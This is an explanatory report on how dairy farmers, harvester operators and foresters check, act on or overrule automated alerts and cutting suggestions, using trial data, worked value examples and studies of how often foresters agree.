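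The interviewed farmers had mostly left the alert settings as they were at installation, partly for lack of time. This is a missed opportunity, because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cases, and a farmer with few staff might want a different balance from the one the manufacturer chose. One farmer wanted to know which cows were about to become sick, rather than which were already sick. Earlier warnings would give him more time for treatment, but more of them would look false when he checked the cows.

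### When staff do examine the flagged cows

In Ag Proud's *Automated health monitoring using sensors*, Cornell University professor Julio Giordano describes two trials in which researchers there tested what alerts achieve when people act on them. In cows that had recently calved, a low health score from a neck tag or a fall in milk yield led to a clinical examination.

The first trial compared examining cows in response to alerts or visible signs of illness with a routine of daily examinations. Staff gave one group of 625 cows a full examination every day from the third to the tenth day after calving, and later if a cow's yield fell or she looked ill. They examined the other 624 cows only after an alert or if someone noticed signs of illness. A conference abstract by Cabrera and Giordano reports that the researchers assigned the cows to the groups at random. Staff diagnosed disease in 17%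 of the first group and 14% of the second, which they examined far less often. Milk yield and the risk of a cow leaving the herd did not differ significantly over 150 days, so any cases that the alerts missed were probably mild.

People still had to watch the cows, because about 15 to 20% of the sick cows in the alert group never triggered a collar alert. Staff found these cows by eye.

The second trial compared alerts with observation alone, the method most farms in New York state use. Dairy Herd Management's *The Cost of Missing Sick Fresh Cows* reports an economic analysis of what appears to be the same trial, which included 1,192 cows on a Colorado farm.

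| First three weeks after calving, unless stated | Alerts | Observation only |
|---|---|---|
| Cows examined | 61% | 24% |
| Cows diagnosed with a disorder | 37% | 22% |
| Cows treated | nearly 33% | 20% |
| Milk per cow | 523 kg | 495 kg |
| Sold or dead within 100 days | 12% | 17% |

About 92% of the cows that people picked out by eye and examined had a disorder, compared with 61% of those examined in the alert group. But people choosing by eye also missed more sick cows, as the Dutch farmers did. For every 100 cows, the alerts led staff to examine 37 more and diagnose 15 more, so about two in five of the extra cows examined had a disorder. That share is much higher than the 7% among the alerts that Dutch farmers skipped, partly because the trial counted several diseases and all its cows had just calved.

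The extra checks left the alert group about $11 per cow ahead after the costs of monitoring and treatment, or roughly $73 for each additional diagnosis. This result held in 80 to 100% of simulations with other prices, depending on the method. But cows in the observation group weren't examined until the next day, so some of the benefit may have come from earlier examination rather than from the alerts.

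Accounts of the extra work vary. Ag Proud says about 50% more cows were examined, while the figures in the table imply two and a half times as many. Hoard's Dairyman's *Decisions must stem from data* says staff sorted 16 cows for examination in the alert group and five in the other. These may be different ways of counting. The difference matters to a farm that is short of staff, because the trial measured the value of alerts that somebody acted on. A farmer who checks one alert in five should not expect the same return.

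### What learned models change

Machine learning could help by raising better alerts or by sorting the existing ones. Eckelkamp and Bewley tried the first approach with the Kentucky data. Their machine-learning models reached a sensitivity of 67 to 90%, far above the fixed rule's 13 to 48%, but specificity fell to between 42 and 87%. Even with the best figure from each range, which may not belong to the same model, the invented herd would produce 18 true alerts and about 257 false ones. If the farmer checked them all, she would find more sick cows than with the fixed rule, but only 7% of the alerts would be true. The abstract also gives an accuracy of up to 99%, but accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so that figure and the other ranges cannot all be right.

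Steeneveld and colleagues tried sorting alerts with a simple statistical model that used the robot's measurements and the cow's history to estimate the probability that each alert was true. The model removed 35% of the false alerts but also 10% of the true ones. On their farm, that would raise the share of true alerts only from about 1.4% to 2%. The model may still have been better than common practice, since 65% of Dutch farmers with milking robots in an earlier survey had no explicit rule for choosing which cows to check.

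Both of these tests are old. Some commercial systems now use machine learning, but few independent tests from 2025 or 2026 measure how well a learned model's alerts perform on working farms and what farmers do with them. For half of its alerts to be true when 1% of cows are sick, even a newer model with a sensitivity of 80% would need a specificity of about 99.2%. For clinical mastitis, at four cases in 10,000 milkings, it would need about 99.97%.

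Selective checking also makes it harder to train such a model. Developers need examples of true and false alerts, but farm records mainly confirm the alerts that somebody checked. If developers count the rest as false, as Steeneveld and colleagues had to, the model will learn to give low scores to the kinds of sick cow that farmers already overlook. To avoid this, a farm would have to examine a random sample of the alerts it normally ignores.

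## When should a harvester operator overrule the cutting computer?

A harvester operator has to judge a cutting suggestion while the stem is moving through the machine. He should overrule the computer when he has good evidence of something the machine does not measure, such as rot or a bend. Preferring a different log length is a much weaker reason, because the computer compares lengths and prices better than he can. The trials broadly support this, although few measured the logs' value at a sawmill.

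### From the first few metres to a cut

The harvester's head grips the felled stem, and rollers pull it past knives that strip off the branches while sensors measure its length and diameter. The computer has to suggest a cut after measuring only the first few metres, so it predicts the shape of the rest. *Creation of value through a harvester on-board bucking optimization system* (Labelle and Huß, 2018) describes how the Opti4G software does this. It compares the start of the stem with the last 180 stems of the same species, picks the eight closest matches and averages them. It then corrects the prediction every ten seconds using new measurements.

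A price table gives the value of each product by length and diameter. In the German forest where Labelle and Huß tested the system, the most valuable product was a 5 m sawlog at least 40 cm thick at its thin end. Per cubic metre, ordinary sawlogs were worth 77 to 95% as much, and standard pulpwood 68%. The computer calculates the value of every cutting pattern that fits the predicted stem and proposes the most valuable one. If the operator rejects it, the computer offers the next most valuable pattern.

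A common way to search the patterns is dynamic programming, which starts at the top of the stem and works down. If *V*(*x*) is the most that the stem above height *x* can earn, then

*V*(*x*) = the largest value of [price of the log from *x* to *x* + *l*] + *V*(*x* + *l*),

where *l* can be any permitted log length. When the calculation reaches the butt, the thick end of the stem, it has already found the best way to cut everything above each possible first log.

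The optimiser's prediction draws on earlier stems, but no trained model judges the quality of the wood.

*The Effect of Two Bucking Methods on Scots Pine Lumber Quality* (Uusitalo, Kokko and Kivinen, 2004) describes several ways to use the software. In automatic bucking, the operator changes the proposed cuts only occasionally. He can also mark where a zone of better or worse wood begins and ends, and the computer then finds the best cuts within those limits, but marking the zones slows the work. Or he can press a button for each preset log length, in which case the computer suggests no cuts and he has nothing to overrule. Labelle and Huß say this manual method was the most common in Germany.

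### What the machine does not measure

Length and diameter measurements can't be used to tell whether a stem is rotten inside. In their Swedish master's thesis, *Discovering the Future of Rot Detection in Harvesters*, Dahlin and Högberg (2026) report that operators cannot detect rot until they have cut the tree, and may have trouble seeing it even then. Operators must also estimate how far up the stem the rot goes, which novices find especially hard. The thesis cites an estimate that rot costs Swedish forestry between 800 million and 1.1 billion kronor a year.

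Bends are the most common reason why Swedish sawmills reject pine logs, according to *Mätning av krök och virkeskvalitet med mobila sensorer på skördare* (Lindgren, Hannrup and colleagues, 2026), a report on harvester sensors. A long, gentle bend, called sweep, is hard to notice when it points towards or away from the cab, and the operator can't remove it by cutting out a single spot. The lowest 4.3 m of a stem may make a straight enough log while the lowest 5.5 m does not, so the operator has to judge every possible log separately.

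Knots matter most in pine, because they lower the grade of the sawn timber. Finnish operators usually end the lowest log below the first dead branch. But Uusitalo and colleagues point out that the visible branches do not reliably indicate the number or size of the knots inside.

### A 12-metre stem

Suppose a stem is 12 m long. Sawlogs, cut to 4 or 5 m, are worth 10 units per metre, but only the lowest 10 m of the stem is thick enough for them. Pulpwood, cut to 2 or 3 m, is worth 6 units per metre and can come from any part of the stem. The computer proposes two 5 m sawlogs from the butt up, then 2 m of pulpwood, for a total of 50 + 50 + 12 = 112 units.

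The operator then notices what looks like a defect 5.5 m up. If he is right, the mill will pay only the pulpwood price for the second log, and the stem will earn 50 + 30 + 12 = 92. If he instead cuts lengths of 4, 2, 4 and 2 m, the defect ends up in a piece of pulpwood and both sawlogs are sound, so the stem earns 40 + 12 + 40 + 12 = 104.

The table shows the six patterns that are worth most on a sound stem.

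| Pattern, from the butt up (m) | Value if sound | Value with a defect at 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 + 2 | 112 | 92 |
| 5 + 4 + 3 | 108 | 92 |
| 4 + 5 + 3 | 108 | 88 |
| 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 | 104 | 88 |
| 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 | 104 | 88 |
| 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 | 104 | 104 |

Rejecting the first suggestion would not be enough, because the computer would still have no information about the defect. If it simply went down its list, its next two suggestions would be no better than the first, and the operator would have to reject between three and five to reach the right one. The head in the German trial can feed a stem at up to 5 m per second, which leaves little time for this, so the operator would do better to choose the lengths himself, or to mark the defect and let the computer recalculate.

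He also has to be sure enough that the defect is real. The override gives up 2 m of sawlog if the stem is sound, and saves 3 m if it is not. If the chance of a defect is *q*, the override pays on average when

3 × *q* > 2 × (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be more than 40%. The difference between the sawlog and pulpwood prices cancels out, so the answer is the same whether a metre of sawlog is worth a little more than pulpwood or a lot more. It would change if the mill paid nothing for the defective log. The computer's pattern would then earn only 62, and it would make sense to override if there was more than a 16% chance of a defect.

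A correct suggestion can also look wrong. Sawmills often want a particular mix of lengths, and some software raises the price of lengths in short supply. If the mill ran short of 4 m logs and the software priced them at 12 units per metre, the best pattern for a sound stem would be 4 + 4 + 2 + 2, worth 120. An operator who saw some wood fit for sawlogs going to pulp might override the suggestion and send the mill another 5 m log that it did not need.

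The computer can also mispredict the stem's shape. Suppose the stem narrows faster than predicted, so that only the lowest 8.5 m is thick enough for sawlogs. Cutting the stem into lengths of 4, 4, 2 and 2 m would earn 104. But if the saw has already cut a 5 m log, the remaining 3.5 m of thick wood is too short for another sawlog, and the stem earns 92. The computer corrects its prediction as the stem moves through the harvester head, but it cannot undo earlier cuts.

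### The German spruce trial

Labelle and Huß tested Opti4G in April 2016 in an 80-year-old spruce forest in Bavaria. They randomly assigned ten forest trails to cutting with or without the computer's suggestions. One very experienced operator did all the work, with the same price table and the same instruction to maximise each tree's value in both cases. He could reject the suggestions because of poor wood quality or a stem shape the system could not detect.

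The main analysis covered 286 trees, 173 without the suggestions and 113 with them. Revenue was about 3% higher with the suggestions, at €99.90 per cubic metre of logs compared with €96.60 without them. Productivity was 12% higher overall with the suggestions, and up to 17% higher in trees without broken tops.

Part of the productivity gain came from workers using chainsaws to fell trees beyond the harvester's reach, which saved the harvester time. They did this more often on the trails where the computer made suggestions. With the same mix of chainsaw-felled and harvester-felled trees on trails with and without suggestions, the overall gain would be about 10%.

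Revenue per cubic metre of logs also leaves out how much of each tree became logs. Working on his own, the operator turned 70% of the standing volume into logs, compared with 68% with the suggestions. Multiplying these shares by the revenue gives about €67.60 per standing cubic metre without the suggestions and €67.90 with them, a difference too small to favour either. For trees without broken tops, revenue was slightly higher without the suggestions, at about €68 against €67. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers doubted some of the tree heights used to calculate standing volume. But a forest owner sells whole trees, so the 3% may overstate what she would gain.

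In the trial, the operator began by cutting a piece of pallet wood, pulpwood or waste from the butt of 112 of 266 stems (42%) when he worked without the computer's suggestions, but only 10 of 169 (6%) when he had them. Labelle and Huß doubt that the wood was so much worse on one set of trails, or that the operator simply failed to step in when the computer made suggestions. They suggest that he habitually cut off the butt when he saw certain signs.

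If many of those butts were sound, the computer corrected a habit that was losing money. If they were rotten, some of the sawlogs he cut with the computer's help were rotten too. The trial's results don't show which was the case, because the researchers calculated revenue from the products the harvester recorded, not from what a mill paid. At the trial's prices, the 3% gain would disappear if the mill downgraded an extra 11% or so of the computer-assisted wood from sawlogs to pulpwood.

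Other operators may not get the same increase in speed. Bouchard (2016), in *Automatisation de la fonction de façonnage de deux têtes d'abatteuses-façonneuses*, compared manual, semi-automatic and automatic cutting by five operators in Quebec. Productivity differed significantly between levels of automation for only one operator, and the share of logs that met the length specifications differed significantly for two. Bouchard also discussed practical problems, including price lists, calibration and training.

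### Pine and its knots

Pine is harder for the software to handle. An earlier German study in a stand of mature pine found that operator-led cutting earned more per cubic metre in the larger trees. According to Labelle and Huß, the software predicted stem shape with a method designed for Scandinavian pines, which could not deal with the crowns of the Bavarian ones. Better data on the shape of the local trees might therefore remove the operator's advantage.

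The Finnish researchers, Uusitalo and colleagues, started from a different complaint, that harvester operators continually had to disregard the computer's suggestions in pine because of knots and other defects. They gave this as the reason for their study but did not measure it. In 2001, two operators cut 100 pines without suggestions, and the researchers then had all the logs sawn and recorded the knots every 10 cm. They also simulated how the software would have cut the same stems and worked out what grades of timber would have resulted.

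The researchers chose half of the 100 trees for their low dead branches, because they expected these to be the hardest to cut well. The operators and the software agreed completely on only two stems, and chose the same length for the lowest log in 22. Yet the share of good timber hardly changed, and automatic cutting would have matched the lengths customers wanted more closely.

Operators who overrule the computer because of knots may therefore gain little for their effort. The study doesn't support ignoring rot or bends, because the grades it compared depended only on knots.

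### Why the Canadian figure is an upper bound

Bennemann, Labelle and colleagues (2026), in *Actual and Mathematical Bucking*, report by far the largest gain. They measured the logs harvester operators had cut from 315 maples and yellow birches in New Brunswick, then used an optimiser called BuckR to calculate the best cuts for the same trees. The logs from BuckR's cuts would have been worth 112% more on average and contained 84% more wood.

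No operator saw these patterns, and BuckR had no data on rot, forks or cankers (diseased wounds in the bark), so it treated the whole main stem as sound and priced it by size alone. Real defects can only reduce what those patterns would earn, so 112% is best read as an upper limit on what better cutting of these stems could achieve. The researchers call their gains "likely over-estimated".

The comparison also penalises operators for good overrides. In the 12 m stem, an operator who cuts around a real defect produces logs worth 104 units instead of 92. A program that doesn't account for the defect also values these logs at 104, but it calculates that the stem could have yielded 112, so it records a loss of 8 units instead of a gain of 12.

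Much of the difference came from the tops of the trees. The operators stopped at an average stem diameter of 24 cm, while BuckR continued to about 9 cm and always added at least one pulpwood log after the last sawlog. Bennemann and colleagues suggest that operators may have stopped early because employers in the area usually pay them by output, because their machines had no saw for the top, or because managers wanted less pulpwood. Better cutting suggestions would not change any of these reasons. Earlier studies that accounted for defects found gains of 30 to 40%. That range is probably a better guide for hardwoods, though those studies did not involve harvesters cutting logs in the forest.

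### How much better information could add

Modern harvesters choose log lengths that leave little room for improvement. Skogforsk, Sweden's forestry research institute, tested seven harvester systems in autumn 2025. Going by the machines' own measurements, the systems captured an average of 99.1% of the highest theoretical value. When researchers measured the logs themselves, the figure fell to 97.8%, mainly because of errors in the machines' length and diameter readings. An operator who changed the suggested lengths would therefore have only about 2% of the value left to gain, and would rarely know which readings were wrong. Skogforsk suggests that further progress could come from better handling of bends and internal decay.

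These results depend on well-calibrated machines. A much older study, *Value recovery from two mechanized bucking operations in the southeastern United States* (Boston and Murphy, 2003), found that one operation recovered 94% of the best possible value and the other only 58%. Most of the second operation's loss came from poor length measurement, which left many logs too short to sell as intended. The remedy is to measure a few logs by hand and recalibrate the machine, since overruling individual suggestions would leave the fault in place.

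After a Canadian test compared a harvester with a sawmill's own cutting system, the researchers recommended limiting operators' decisions as far as possible. The operator recovered C$133.43 per cubic metre, while simulations gave C$134.83 for software on a harvester and C$136.14 for the sawmill system. The operator's result was about 1% below the harvester software's, a difference of C$560,000 a year for a mill of that size. This is a good reason to let the software choose lengths, but the test also found that harvester software was limited partly by its lack of information about bends, which an operator told never to intervene could not supply.

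In an Oregon test in June 1989, Olsen, Pilkerton and colleagues used a program called BUCK to help a harvester operator choose his cuts. It raised the total value by 7.5%, or about $6.40 per tree. They calculated that the gain could have been 19.6% if the computer had received more accurate information about each tree's quality before cutting, which means the better information would have added more than the program did. These percentages should not be applied to a modern harvester because the machines of 1989 are long out of date, but an operator today still has to supply most of the information about defects.

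### Operators' reasons for overruling a suggestion

Operators also depart from the computer's cutting pattern for reasons unrelated to defects. In the German trial, the forester had said he preferred 5 m sawlogs, and Labelle and Huß thought the operator found this hard to ignore when cutting without the computer's suggestions. More than 75% of the wood he cut without suggestions became 5 m sawlogs. With suggestions, more than half became 4 m sawlogs, which sold for the same price per cubic metre. The contractor also wanted the highest possible output, and longer logs mean fewer cuts.

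The last two columns of the table below are inferences from how each reason works.

| Reason for overruling | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rot or a bend | The operator can see it and judge how far it extends | He cuts off sound wood, or leaves some of the defect in the sawlog |
| Knots | The mill pays much less for knotty logs | The branches are a poor guide to the knots inside |
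| Someone prefers another length | The preference is missing from the price table | He loses value on every stem, when someone could update the table once |
| Speed | The time saved is worth more than the wood lost | He earns more by the cubic metre while the forest owner earns less |
| Distrust of the measurements | A check by hand has shown an error | He corrects by eye a fault that needs recalibration |

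Payment by volume can also discourage good overrides. Cutting around the defect in the 12 m stem is more work for the operator because it produces four pieces instead of three, but the extra 12 units go to whoever sells the logs.

### How often operators intervene

Published counts of how often operators reject the computer's suggestions are hard to find. The German data on butt pieces come closest, but they compare an operator's work with and without suggestions and don't show how many he rejected. The Finnish data on stems show how often operators' cuts would differ from the software's, but those operators never saw the software's cuts.

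Harvesters record how they cut each stem. *Rot or not?* uses these records from 10,402 clear-cut stands in Finland to identify rotten spruces by the way operators cut them. This makes it possible to map rot over a huge area, but this relies on operators usually having been right. If operators habitually cut off sound butts, as suspected in the German trial, those cuts could look like rot in the data.

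Skogforsk's *Nationell kartläggning av förekomsten av röta i gran* (2026) maps rot in Swedish spruce. It uses harvester records from 13.7 million trees, and 19% of those large enough for sawlogs had rot damage, according to a summary by Axel in the newsletter Boreal Tech Brief. The share ranged from 10% in the far north to 23% in central and southern Sweden.

These rates are well below the 40% threshold from the 12 m stem. The threshold is the same if the possible defect is rot in the lowest 2 m, because cutting 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 again loses 2 m of sawlog in a sound stem and saves 3 m in a rotten one. Operators who cut off every butt as a precaution would lose money on average. They need a sign, such as dark wood on the cut surface, that makes rot much more likely than usual in that tree. If they see rot there, they can cut a short piece and look again to find out how far it extends.

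To measure how well operators overrule the cutting computer, the harvester would have to record the cutting pattern the computer proposed and the operator's reason for changing it. Someone would also have to trace each log to the mill and record its grade there.

### Sensors for bends and scars

Sensors could take over part of the operator's search for defects, but Bennemann and colleagues write that defect-detecting sensors in the harvester head are not yet commercially available. Dahlin and Högberg designed a rot detector and a display to help operators choose their cuts, but their work is a design concept rather than a tested sensor.

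Lindgren and colleagues mounted laser scanners on a harvester's cab at two pine sites near Umeå in northern Sweden. The scanners measured standing trees, so the computer could in principle have had data on a bend before the first cut. The software detected 202 of 288 trees. It missed more trees on the right of the machine, where the crane blocked the view.

The researchers checked the sweep between 1 and 5 m above the ground against measurements from a stationary scanner. The typical error was about 9 mm after they excluded one tree that the harvester had scanned as it fell. Including it raised the error of one of the two scanners to 29 mm. The average tree was bent only about 17 mm, so the test included few of the bends that matter most to a sawmill. They also left out the lowest metre of the stem, which is part of what is usually the most valuable log.

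They then used data from the stationary scanner to simulate how a cutting computer could use such information. In one bent tree, normal cutting produced a bottom log that the mill would reject, and the tree was worth 112.8 kronor. When the computer took the bend into account, it cut a short pulpwood log from the worst part and two straight sawlogs above it, which raised the value by 39% to 156.5 kronor. This example is favourable because most trees have no serious bend and would gain little.

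The project also trained a model to find open scars on trunks in photographs. It had only 61 pictures, taken with phones and a tablet from closer to the trees than the harvester's camera would be. The model did fairly well on the 12 pictures held back for testing, but the researchers conclude that practical use would require far more training data, preferably from the harvester's camera.

False alarms could quickly cancel the gains from a defect sensor. Suppose that one in ten of the 12 m stems has the defect, and a sensor detects 80% of these but also flags 10% of the sound stems. About 47% of its alerts are true, just enough to justify cutting around the defect every time. Over 1,000 stems, this saves 960 units on the defective stems and loses 720 on the sound ones, for a net gain of 240, or about 0.2% of the stems' total value. A perfect sensor would gain 1,200. If the sensor flagged 20%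 of the sound stems, only 31% of its alerts would be true, and an operator who followed them all would lose 480 units. The operator would then do better to look again at each flagged stem, if this doesn't stop the machine for long.

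## How do foresters use automated tree selection, maps and alerts?

In a Finnish trial, harvester operators choosing which trees to fell used a display that showed where trees stood too close together. It made little difference to their speed or to the quality of the forest they left. Foresters who mark the same stand often pick different trees, so it is hard to say which choices were right. Alerts about beetles, fires or illegal felling are easier to verify, but only if somebody checks them in time.

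### From laser pulses to a tree count

Thinning is the removal of some trees so that the others grow better. Finnish operators usually thin from below, taking out the smaller and poorer trees. Removing too few leaves the rest crowded, while removing too many slows the stand's growth and makes it more vulnerable to wind and snow. Foresters rarely mark the trees beforehand, so the operator chooses each one from the cab.

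Pohjala (2026), in *Analysing the human–machine–forest interaction in cut‑to‑length harvesters*, reports that only 26% of the thinnings inspected by the Finnish Forest Centre, mostly from 2022 and 2023, met national recommendations. Another 65% were satisfactory, and 9% broke the Forest Act. The biggest problem over the years has been removing too many trees.

The manufacturer Ponsse has developed the Thinning Density Assistant to help machine operators thin forests. A scanner on the front of the cab uses laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding objects. Software turns these distances into a three-dimensional picture, finds the trunks and maps the trees around the machine. The map shows crowded areas in red and stumps as white dots. The system also counts the trees still standing and shows the distance to the last strip road, the track the machine drives along. The operator enters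 a target density and still chooses every tree to cut.

Laser scanning gives only approximate tree counts. *Utilising mobile laser scanning point clouds to assess harvesting quality in thinning* (Sagar, Pohjala and colleagues) compared field measurements with counts from a handheld scanner. The average count was almost right, but the typical error was 113 trees per hectare, or 20%, so a plot with a count of 600 trees per hectare could easily have 500 or 700. The software was particularly unreliable for small trees and spruces. Scanning from a harvester is harder because the machine drives along each strip road without circling back to correct its position.

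### Five operators and a 1% gain

Pohjala (2025) tested the display with five operators, who thinned four pine and birch stands in central Finland in 2023, partly with it and partly without it. He used video to time their work on 4,967 trees. After he adjusted for tree size and the number of trees removed, productivity was 1.2% higher with the display in first thinnings and 1.0% higher in later ones. Each gain came to about 0.3 seconds per tree, and neither was statistically significant. The table gives the results for first thinnings.

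| Operator | Years of experience | Had used the system before | Change in time per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | No | −0.4% |
| B | 3 | Yes | −1.8% |
| C | 15 | Yes | −6.0% |
| D | 4 | Yes | +4.5% |
| E | 30 | Yes | −1.3% |

The average gain depends on operator C. Without him, the other four would have been about 0.3% slower with the display.

The 0.4% saving for operator A is probably too favourable. When he used the display, the time he spent on jobs such as planning, clearing undergrowth and stacking logs rose from 2.4 to 4.3 seconds per tree. Pohjala saw no such effect in the others, so he used the same average time for every operator. With A's own times, the saving becomes a loss of about 7%. Some of that loss may have come from learning a new system, in which case that part would shrink with practice.

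The measured gain would save a contractor roughly €870 to €1,120 a year, depending on how much of the work is thinning. At that rate, the system would pay for itself only if it cost no more than about €2,900 to €4,200.

The operators' opinions of the display don't match these times well. The two under 30 rated its overall usefulness 8.5 out of 10 on average, while the three older ones rated it 3.3. The younger two were probably B and D, who had the least experience, and D worked more slowly with the display. He may still have been right to value it if he spent the extra time choosing better trees.

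The display had no significant effect on mental workload, although the older operators reported slightly more effort and stress with it. They had to look at a separate screen and match its map to the trees outside. The benefit was no greater at night, when a map might be expected to help most. Some operators took several weeks to return the questionnaire, so their memories may have faded.

Sagar and colleagues found no significant effect on the quality of the thinning either. Operators damaged 2.3% of the remaining trees with the display and 1.9% without it, both well below the 5% limit. But there was little to improve, because nearly all the plots met the recommendations with or without the display, while only about a quarter of thinnings did in the national inspections. The operators were skilled and had a camera in the cab, and they may have worked more carefully than usual.

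Ponsse was closely involved in this research. Sagar works for the company, and its head of research and development was one of Pohjala's supervisors. The results are not especially favorable to the product, which is some reassurance against bias.

### How closely operators kept to the target

The display doesn't recommend particular trees, so there are no rejected suggestions to count. As a rough substitute, the table below compares the number of trees left standing per hectare with the target. The number left standing is each stand's average density before thinning minus the number of trees felled per hectare.

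| Stand | Target (trees per hectare) | Left with the display | Left without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young pine | 600 | 635 | 537 |
| Older pine | 400 | 500 | 578 |
| Young birch | 800 | 657 | 490 |
| Older birch | 400 | 421 | 411 |

The field measurements showed no significant difference between thinning with and without the display. A cruder, less reliable calculation suggests that the display helped, with operators missing the target by an average of about 75 trees per hectare with it and 140 without it. But density varied a lot between plots before the thinning, and operators may have aimed for something else when the target wasn't on screen.

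Sagar and colleagues suggest that operators often relied on their own judgement instead of the display, which would explain the weak results. Another possible explanation is that the display only showed skilled operators what they could already see.

### When a forester marks the trees

Researchers can use paint marks to simulate software that selects individual trees. In *Effect of Prior Tree Marking on Cutting Productivity and Harvesting Quality* (Pohjala, Vahtila and colleagues, 2024), a forester marked the trees to fell on some plots in eight Finnish stands. Four experienced operators followed the marks on those plots and chose the trees themselves on the others. Productivity was 2.8% higher with marks in first thinnings and 2.7% higher in later ones, but neither gain was statistically significant.

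The marks narrowed the productivity gap between the fastest and slowest operators in first thinnings from 12.5% to 7.9%. The density display widened the gap from 22% to 26%. This may be because operators don't have to choose the trees themselves when they are marked, while a map gives them more information to interpret.

Operators also kept closer to the recommended density when the trees were marked. In first thinnings, only the unmarked plots fell below the lower limit. But when operators chose for themselves, they picked out poor-quality trees almost as accurately as the forester. They needed more help with how many trees to take than with which ones, so a system that counts trees may address the right problem even if the first version achieved little.

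The operators didn't follow every mark. Sometimes they had to fell an unmarked tree to reach a marked one, or they left a marked tree that was hard to reach and took an easier one instead. The forester had ignored the machine's limits when choosing trees, so some of these overrides added information that the marks lacked. Others may just have saved time. The operators said aloud or on camera when they departed from the marks, which would also be an easy way to collect reasons for overriding software.

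### Foresters choose different trees

Nobody can count an operator's departures as mistakes without knowing which trees he should have felled. Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Rating experiments in forestry*, analysed 36 British experiments in which groups of 9 to 20 people independently marked the same trees. About 95% worked for state forestry services, in jobs ranging from machine operator to forest manager. Their agreement was only "slight to fair", much lower than in comparable medical experiments. They agreed more when thinning from below than in crown thinning, which aims to remove large trees that compete with the best ones.

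The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

*Adoption of new silvicultural methods in Mediterranean forests* reports agreement among Italian foresters as a kappa score, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means that everyone made the same choices. The score was 0.244 for a conventional thinning method and 0.062 for a newer, "systemic" one.

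It is easier to see what these values mean by following two foresters. If each marks a share *m* of the trees, the chance that the second has marked a tree that the first marked is

*m* + kappa × (1 − *m*).

Suppose two foresters each mark 30% of the trees. Of every 100 trees the first forester marks, the second would also mark about 47 with the conventional method and 34 with the newer one, compared with 30 if the second chose at random.

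Experience doesn't reliably make people agree more about which trees to select. In the Italian study, people without a forestry background agreed with one another about as much as the foresters did on the conventional method (0.235), and more on the newer one (0.182). This doesn't mean that they chose better, since people can agree because they share a simple habit. In another study, described by Pommerening and colleagues, training in crown thinning raised agreement among novices but lowered it among experts, who were unwilling to adopt the new method. Hedberg (2026) found consistently low agreement among forestry students, and Kruse (2023) found rather low agreement in a Swedish experiment and in 26 British ones.

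People who select trees for removal can disagree about individual trees and still largely agree on the overall result for the forest. In *Comparing tree selection as performed by different professional figures*, Spinelli and Magagnotti (2016) asked foresters, loggers and agronomists to mark the same sites. Most selected the prescribed share of trees and trees of the right size, although individuals differed substantially. The differences didn't depend on profession, and the researchers suggest letting a trained logger choose the trees when the instructions are fairly simple.

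If two equally good pines crowd each other, half of the foresters might fell the left one and half the right one. This counts as disagreement under kappa, even though felling either tree solves the problem and the only bad choices are to fell both or neither.

### What this means for judging a person or a program

Suppose software marks 100 trees, and an operator fells 47 of them and replaces the other 53 with trees of his own choice. We would expect two Italian foresters using the conventional method to disagree this much if each marked 30% of the trees. The 53% override rate is therefore very weak evidence of whether the operator distrusts the software, or of which of them chose better.

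The same problem affects claims about the software's accuracy. A program that matches 47% of one forester's marks may be as good as a second forester, while one that matches 90% has probably learned that forester's preferences. Training it on the most popular choices of a large group wouldn't necessarily help. If foresters were evenly divided over which of two pines to fell, the program could leave both standing because neither had a majority.

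It makes more sense to judge automated tree selection by the resulting stand than tree by tree, looking at how many trees remain, how evenly they are spaced, how many have defects and how many the machine has damaged. Individual trees are a fair test only where nearly everyone agrees on the right choice, for example if the software recommends keeping a badly diseased pine. The best test would be how the stand grows over the following decades, but the software will have been replaced long before then.

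The evidence on operators is more direct than the evidence on foresters. Pohjala timed operators while they used a guidance system, whereas people in the marking experiments chose trees without any software. Those experiments show how much professionals differ, but not whether a forester would accept, change or ignore a program's suggestion.

### Bark beetles, smoke and cleared forest

Someone can usually check whether an alert about a whole forest is correct, but often only by travelling there. The table shows how three common kinds of alert can go wrong.

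| Alert | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm | How a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite map of bark beetle damage | Infested trees that are still green | Drought or recent thinning | Look for boring dust and resin on the trunk |
| Camera that detects smoke | A fire behind a ridge | Dust, fog or steam | Look at the live picture or a second camera |
| Satellite alert for deforestation | Small clearings, or felling under cloud | A change in the leaves with the season | Look at a sharper image, then visit |

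The spruce bark beetle breeds under the bark, and an infested tree can stay green for weeks. Foresters want to remove the tree during that time, before the new beetles fly to neighbouring trees. Satellites detect changes in the light that the crown reflects, but these are clearest once the needles have turned red or fallen off, when the beetles may already have left. A single infested tree is also hard to detect. If each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, a stand with 600 trees per hectare has about six trees per pixel, and five healthy crowns can mask a sick one.

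A forester should therefore use such a map to decide where to start looking, not which trees to fell. If she inspects only the trees it flags, she will confirm a lot of old damage and may miss the green trees that still contain beetles.

A dispatcher can check a smoke alert quickly because the picture is already on the screen. If each check takes 30 seconds, 200 false alarms take 100 minutes, which is well worth it to catch one dangerous fire early. A fire service can therefore accept far more false alarms from a camera than a dairy farmer can from a milking robot. But false alarms may be most frequent on dusty, windy days, when a missed fire would spread fastest, and a tired dispatcher may start dismissing the pictures too quickly.

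A deforestation alert can correctly identify tree loss that was not a crime. A storm may have blown the trees down, a river may have changed course, or the owner may have had a permit to fell them, so someone has to check the land records as well as the forest. Cloud can delay alerts from optical satellite images by weeks. Radar works through cloud, but changes in moisture can cause errors. Both kinds of alert come after the felling, so a visit can protect only the remaining trees.

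Oversight requires the power to intervene as well as information, and the people closest to a clearing may have only the information. A village patrol can confirm that someone has cut down the trees, but it may have no authority to stop them, and confronting them could be dangerous.

### Choosing which stands to cut

Forest planning software works with whole stands, combining an inventory with models of tree growth to search for the schedule of thinning and felling that best meets the owner's aims. Much of the inventory now comes from aircraft and satellites. Tarvainen, Riekki and colleagues note that Finland's open inventory data are generally less accurate for young and mixed stands, especially at the first thinning. The data include averages for each stand but not the spread of tree sizes, so a stand of medium trees could look the same as a mixture of large and small ones. According to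 Pohjala's thesis, foresters still have to visit the forest to judge timber quality and plan around environmentally sensitive places.

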